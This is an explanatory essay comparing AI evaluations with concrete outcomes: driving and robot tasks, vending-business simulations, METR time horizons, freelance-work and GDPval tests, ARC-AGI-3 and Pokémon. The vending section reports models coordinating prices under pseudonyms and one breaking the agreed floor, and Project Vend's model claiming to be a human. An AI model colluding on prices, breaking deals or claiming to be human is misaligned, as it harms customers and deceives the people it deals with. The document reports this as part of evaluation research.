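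Berman and colleagues tested the same models many times, so their results are better evidence that rankings can change. GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly at most of the simple control tasks, but it was the only model that could consistently train a good network for a pinball-like game. Mythos Preview was the best at moving the arm directly, but the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were better at supervising MolmoAct, because Mythos Preview overruled it too often. If changing only the method of control can change the order, the order on one cone course is weak evidence of which model is best at controlling machines in general.

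Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) introduced a test with ten household and industrial tasks for a simulated humanoid. Each model practises a task five times, keeping only the notes and code it writes, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting, so memorising one route won't help. The score doesn't separate a model's skill at controlling the robot from its skill at programming.

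### Models trained for the job

Ramabadran and colleagues recount that language models had been used in real vehicles before the Corolla. Talk2Drive turned spoken requests into settings for existing self-driving software. DriveVLM was a general model with extra training on driving, and a conventional planner refined the paths it proposed. LINGO-2 learned from driving data and drove on public roads. A good drive by any of these would show how well the training or the combined system worked, not what a general model can do without driving training or other driving software.

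Extra training can help less than expected. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google tuned for reasoning about the physical world, scored below the general Gemini 2.5 Pro on Butter-Bench. The gap was only four runs out of 30, and the tuned model may have started from a smaller version of Gemini, so the result doesn't show that the tuning did harm.

In September, the MIT researcher Isola (2026) wrote in *Robot-Use Agents* that robots controlled by language models still performed far worse than purpose-built systems. He thought the general models mattered anyway, because one model on a remote server could operate any internet-connected robot without special training for each. He compared this to a puppeteer who can pick up any puppet.

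By late November, general language models held the top two places in Playground's index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (Playground, 2026) credited GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with much of the recent progress. Precision tasks, which had shown no measurable improvement in the year to August, improved the most. Astra's two successes with the puzzle piece may therefore already understate what the newest models can do. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, also reported that the robots were still slow and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved.

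## Tests with concrete outcomes and no machine

Anyone can understand whether a shop made money or a player finished a game, and testing for these results doesn't require a robot or a car. If outsiders can learn as much from them as from the Corolla drive, the case for physical tests is really a case for tests with concrete outcomes, which testers could run without a safety driver.

Researchers have built such tests around money, human working time, paid work, and puzzles and games.

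### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, the company behind the butter and drone tests, also has models run vending machines. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in a talk, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), that he wanted to know whether an AI could keep a business going, rather than answer a question about how to run one.

In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers on the internet, haggles with them by email, stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on the weather, the season, the day of the week and the price. The web summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists obstacles such as suppliers who ask absurd prices and customers who want refunds. The business also pays a fee of $2 a day, or $730 over the year, so a model that did nothing with its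 $500 would go bankrupt. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. A model that forgets a delivery or trusts a dishonest supplier ends the year with less money, even if each message looks sensible on its own. Short questions about shopkeeping would not show whether a model makes such mistakes over a long run.

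A result in dollars is easy to understand but hard to judge, because few people know what a vending machine ought to earn. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports on an August test in which three models ran competing machines in a simulation of a busy San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 started with $500 and finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in the ordinary version of the test would make about $63,000 in a year. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but Opus 5 could probably have earned much more.

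Luck matters too, because five runs are not many. Suppose a model's final balance varies from run to run with a standard deviation of $3,000 (an invented figure). The standard error of its five-run average is then $3,000/√5, or about $1,340. The averages of two such models would have to differ by about $4,400 before chance became an unlikely explanation.

A test's rules can affect the result as much as how well the models sell. In the August test, the models could email each other under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real shops that fixed prices this way would be breaking competition law, but a bank balance doesn't show whether the money came from good buying or collusion.

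Under the instructions, the business also pays $100 for every million tokens of output. If a run takes 60 to 100 million output tokens, the figure in the same web summary, it would pay $6,000 to $10,000. A model that reasons briefly could then finish with more money than one that runs the business better but reasons at length.

### A real shop in an office

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic told the model that it owned the business, but people still carried the goods. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), Andon Labs had seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies by that August. In all of them, models chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and staff restocked the shelves for a fee.

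In the first phase of an Anthropic test, an AI model ran a shop and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and for a while it insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) recounts these failures before describing a second phase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported that newer models and tools had by then made the shop profitable, but that customers could still manipulate the model.

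The shop in Project Vend went from loss to profit in half a year, but the profit doesn't show how much the model had improved. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the second phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles all at once. Any of these changes could account for the profit.

It is also impossible to rerun a month in a real shop with the same customers and a different model to see what luck contributed. Anthropic partly solved this problem in a later experiment, in which Claude agents bought and sold goods on behalf of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that four independent versions of the market ran at the same time. Only one decided who actually got what, and the other three showed how the same market might have gone.

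Still, the real shop revealed a craze for tungsten cubes, which the simulated one might not have done because a designer would probably not have thought to include it.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, the organisation that had maintainers review AI-written patches, also publishes the best-known chart of AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a Google DeepMind engineer wrote that many people first came across the argument for AI's importance through this chart. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

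METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times people on tasks and then tests models on them. METR first pays people with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks, most of which involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each task, METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. The model then attempts every task six times.

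METR next fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b(log₂ t − log₂ h)))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes, h is the time horizon, and b measures how fast p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%.

Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of tasks of four lengths:

| Human time | Success rate in the test | Success rate on the fitted curve |
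|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 70% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 30% | 32% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 9% |

The best-fitting curve has b ≈ 0.76 and crosses 50% at two hours, which is the model's time horizon, although none of the tasks took two hours. The same curve crosses 80% at about 34 minutes, so anyone who needs the model to succeed four times out of five can expect that only on tasks of about half an hour or less.

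In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy for the best models, and METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

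### What a 27-hour horizon means

The 27 hours describe how hard the task is for a person. They don't mean that the model can work alone for that long, as many people would assume, and METR makes this point in the first answer in its list of frequently asked questions. Models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so one that was five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in under five and a half hours. A model could also run unattended for a week without achieving anything.

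By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count, because it is a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Summaries can also easily leave out the word "half". Faisal (2026) wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models could complete tasks that take an expert a full working week. But 27 hours is about three and a half working days, and METR's curve predicts that a model will fail half the tasks of that length. If success rates fell with task length as they do in the example above, the model would reach 80% only on tasks of about seven and a half hours.

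GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely from task to task at around that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would often have made no difference.

The contractors in METR's comparison also know little about a task before they start, much like a freelancer in their first week. An employee who knows the project could be far quicker. The journalist Derek Thompson reported that Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member, has said people are "reading too much into the graph".

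### How far to trust the hours

Specialists disagree more about the hours than about the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

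According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), other reasonable choices of curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for a model rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

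The most important objection is that most of the tasks METR can use are ones a computer can check, while real work is often less tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

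METR's November update also supports this. It included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new test of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Because hours are a familiar unit, the time horizon is easier to repeat than a SWE-bench percentage, and perhaps easier to misunderstand. Someone who hears "27 hours" will naturally picture three or four days of their own job, and would need to see a few of the tasks to correct that impression.

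### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, including 3D models, animation, audio, architecture and web apps. Scale AI, which created it with the Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because the projects are self-contained and come with a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid about $200.

The test consists of 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total, from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The model has to do the whole job. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work at least as good as the professional's.

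Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, or from 6 projects to about 39. The rate counts every project equally, but the average project paid $600, three times the median, so a few large jobs account for much of the money. As a result, 16.1% of the projects may be worth much more or much less than 16.1% of the $144,000 total.

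OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of work, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*). Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. In a later update by the GDPval team, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. OpenAI didn't report a figure for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

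GDPval treats 50% as parity with the experts, but that threshold is too low when ties count in the model's favour. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers will each win or tie 60% of the time. Compared with 60%, a score of 74% is still good, but less so than when compared with 50%.

Presentation may also sway the graders. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that the models did much worse on plain text than on formatted files such as PDFs and spreadsheets. Neat formatting may have earned credit that the content didn't deserve, as headings and bullet points did on Chatbot Arena.

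One test of paid work suggests that AI matches professionals 16% of the time, and another suggests 74%. Both figures can be right because the jobs differ, and an animation or a building design can fail in ways that a report can't. The standards also differ, since GDPval's graders can prefer one of two documents even if neither is quite fit to send to a client. A newspaper reader who saw only one figure would be reassured or alarmed about their job, depending on which.

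Neither number measures how many jobs AI could take over. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect models that improve on both tests to become more useful in practice, but they object that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained. In most jobs, somebody first has to work out what the task is.

The finished work is probably more informative to the public than the rate. Anyone can compare two animations made from the same brief, although judging whether building plans are sound still takes an architect.

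### Puzzles that people find easy

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with no instructions. The player presses buttons, sees what changes on a coloured grid, and has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and reports that humans can solve every game. The best models scored under 1%.

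The difference was as stark as the one between a teenager and Sol at the first corner. It lasted about six months:

| When | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | under 1% | |
| Around June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

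ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that early models most often failed by noticing what an action did, such as rotating an object, and then building a false theory of the game's rules around it. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself short notes on where everything was, how the objects interacted and which moves to make next. At its highest reasoning setting, in the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

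The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the games" is easy to misread, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs on each level, compared with the median for people who finished that level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48%. By that estimate, GPT-6 Astra scored well above the average tester even in the standard harness.

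### The same model with and without its memory

The two columns of scores for Astra come from the same model playing the same kind of game in two different harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after each action and keeps only the notes the model selects, so the model has to work out the position again at every move. The adapted harness preserves the reasoning and summarises long histories, as OpenAI's own products do.

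OpenAI had complained about this in July. Its engineers ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with those two settings on, and the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. Other companies' models also gained. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 achieved that score in the company's own harness, against 30.16% on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Strands was advertising its software, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, but these factors probably don't explain the whole gap of nearly 70 points.

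ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a standard set-up without special settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to use the standard set-up for ranking models. The adapted score is more useful to someone who wants to know what an AI product can do, because products on sale keep their plans from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

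Neither score measures the model alone, because both runs used a harness, just as Astra's drive used openpilot. News reports tended to pick one score. OpenAI's launch announcement featured the 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated the 62.7%, which used the standard harness, as what the model scored by itself.

### Finishing Pokémon

Pokémon FireRed, a children's adventure game from 2004, is easier to explain than a puzzle with no rules. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures and finally beats a group of champions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 have both finished it, working from pictures of the screen. This matters because a harness can also read the game's memory and give the model its exact position, which removes much of the difficulty.

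Finishing Pokémon is a result that needs no scoring rule, and millions of people know roughly what it takes for a child who has never played before. But a model was probably trained on many guides to the game, so finishing it is weaker evidence that the model can explore an unfamiliar world. A newer game avoids this problem. OpenAI cites a run, shared by Mollick, in which Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after Sol's training data ended.

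Sol's record shows why viewers should be careful about what they infer from any of these results. In one summer the model finished a long adventure game and scored 7.8% on puzzles that ordinary people can solve. In September it couldn't steer round the first corner of a parking lot. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that Hong found it below Epoch AI's standard for employees on every task.

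### The tests compared

| Test | Can a layperson see the outcome? | Is the difficulty familiar? | Unit | Independent runs | Cost | How easily could a company train for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingBench | Yes, on video | Yes, for people | Share of a course | 1 trial per model | $0.65–$9.75 in tokens per trial, plus a car and a safety driver | Hard, but easier if the course stays the same |
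| SWE-bench Verified | No | No | Share of 500 bugs | 500 tasks | Computing only | Easily, since answers have leaked |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Yes, as a balance | Partly | Dollars | 5 | 60–100 million output tokens per run | Fairly easily, in a similar simulation |
| Project Vend | Yes | Mostly | Profit or loss | 1 shop | Stock and staff time | Hard |
| METR time horizon | No | The hours are, the tasks aren't | Human hours at 50% success | 6 on each of about 230 tasks in the old set | At least one to two weeks of calendar time per model | Fairly easily, on similar tasks |
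| Remote Labor Index | Yes, for many projects | Partly | Share of projects | 240 projects | Evaluators' time | Hard, with so many kinds of work |
| GDPval | Partly | Partly | Share of wins and ties | 1,320 tasks | Experts' time | Style easily, substance less so |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes, after a few minutes' play | Score against human actions | 55 unpublished games | $17,000–$50,000 for GPT-6 Astra on the whole set | Fairly easily, on similar games |
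| Pokémon FireRed | Yes | Yes | Finished or not | Often 1 | Many hours of play | Easily |

The entries on training are judgements rather than measurements. Companies can train to some extent even for the tests with unpublished tasks. About 85% of METR's older tasks were private, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that the source of many of them publishes a description of each, so a company could practise on similar tasks, such as cybersecurity contests.

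The costs are also less predictable than they look. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 1.5% and cost more than $10,000 to run on 55 games. If GPT-6 Astra played the same number of games, its best standard run cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. A driving trial was cheap by comparison at $9.75 in tokens, though that excludes the cost of having someone behind the wheel.

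### What a machine adds

The Corolla drive is easy to follow mostly because its outcome is concrete. Games and simulated shops can have equally clear outcomes. A viewer can understand that a player finished a game, or that a simulated shop turned $500 into $11,182, as easily as that a car reached the blue cones. These tests also allow more runs, since nobody has to reset a car.

A test can also require a model to act in real time or work from pictures without using a physical machine. The car in the browser slalom game kept moving while the model reasoned, as the Corolla did, whereas ARC-AGI-3 and the simulated shop wait. In the Pokémon runs, models worked from pictures.

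Real-world tests have the advantage of exposing models to problems nobody planned, whether or not they involve a machine. In the driving test, the car started too fast and its steering lagged after a stop, and the models had to cope with both. Anthropic's office shop involved no machine, but its customers behaved in ways nobody had scripted.

Practice is also slower with a machine. People and models had already played more than a million games of ARC-AGI-3 by the time ARC Prize analysed the failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Each attempt at parking a real Corolla took a minute or two in September. With five minutes to reset after each attempt, a million attempts would take more than eleven years with one car running day and night. A company would use a simulator instead, so the model would first encounter the real car's faults on the day of the test.
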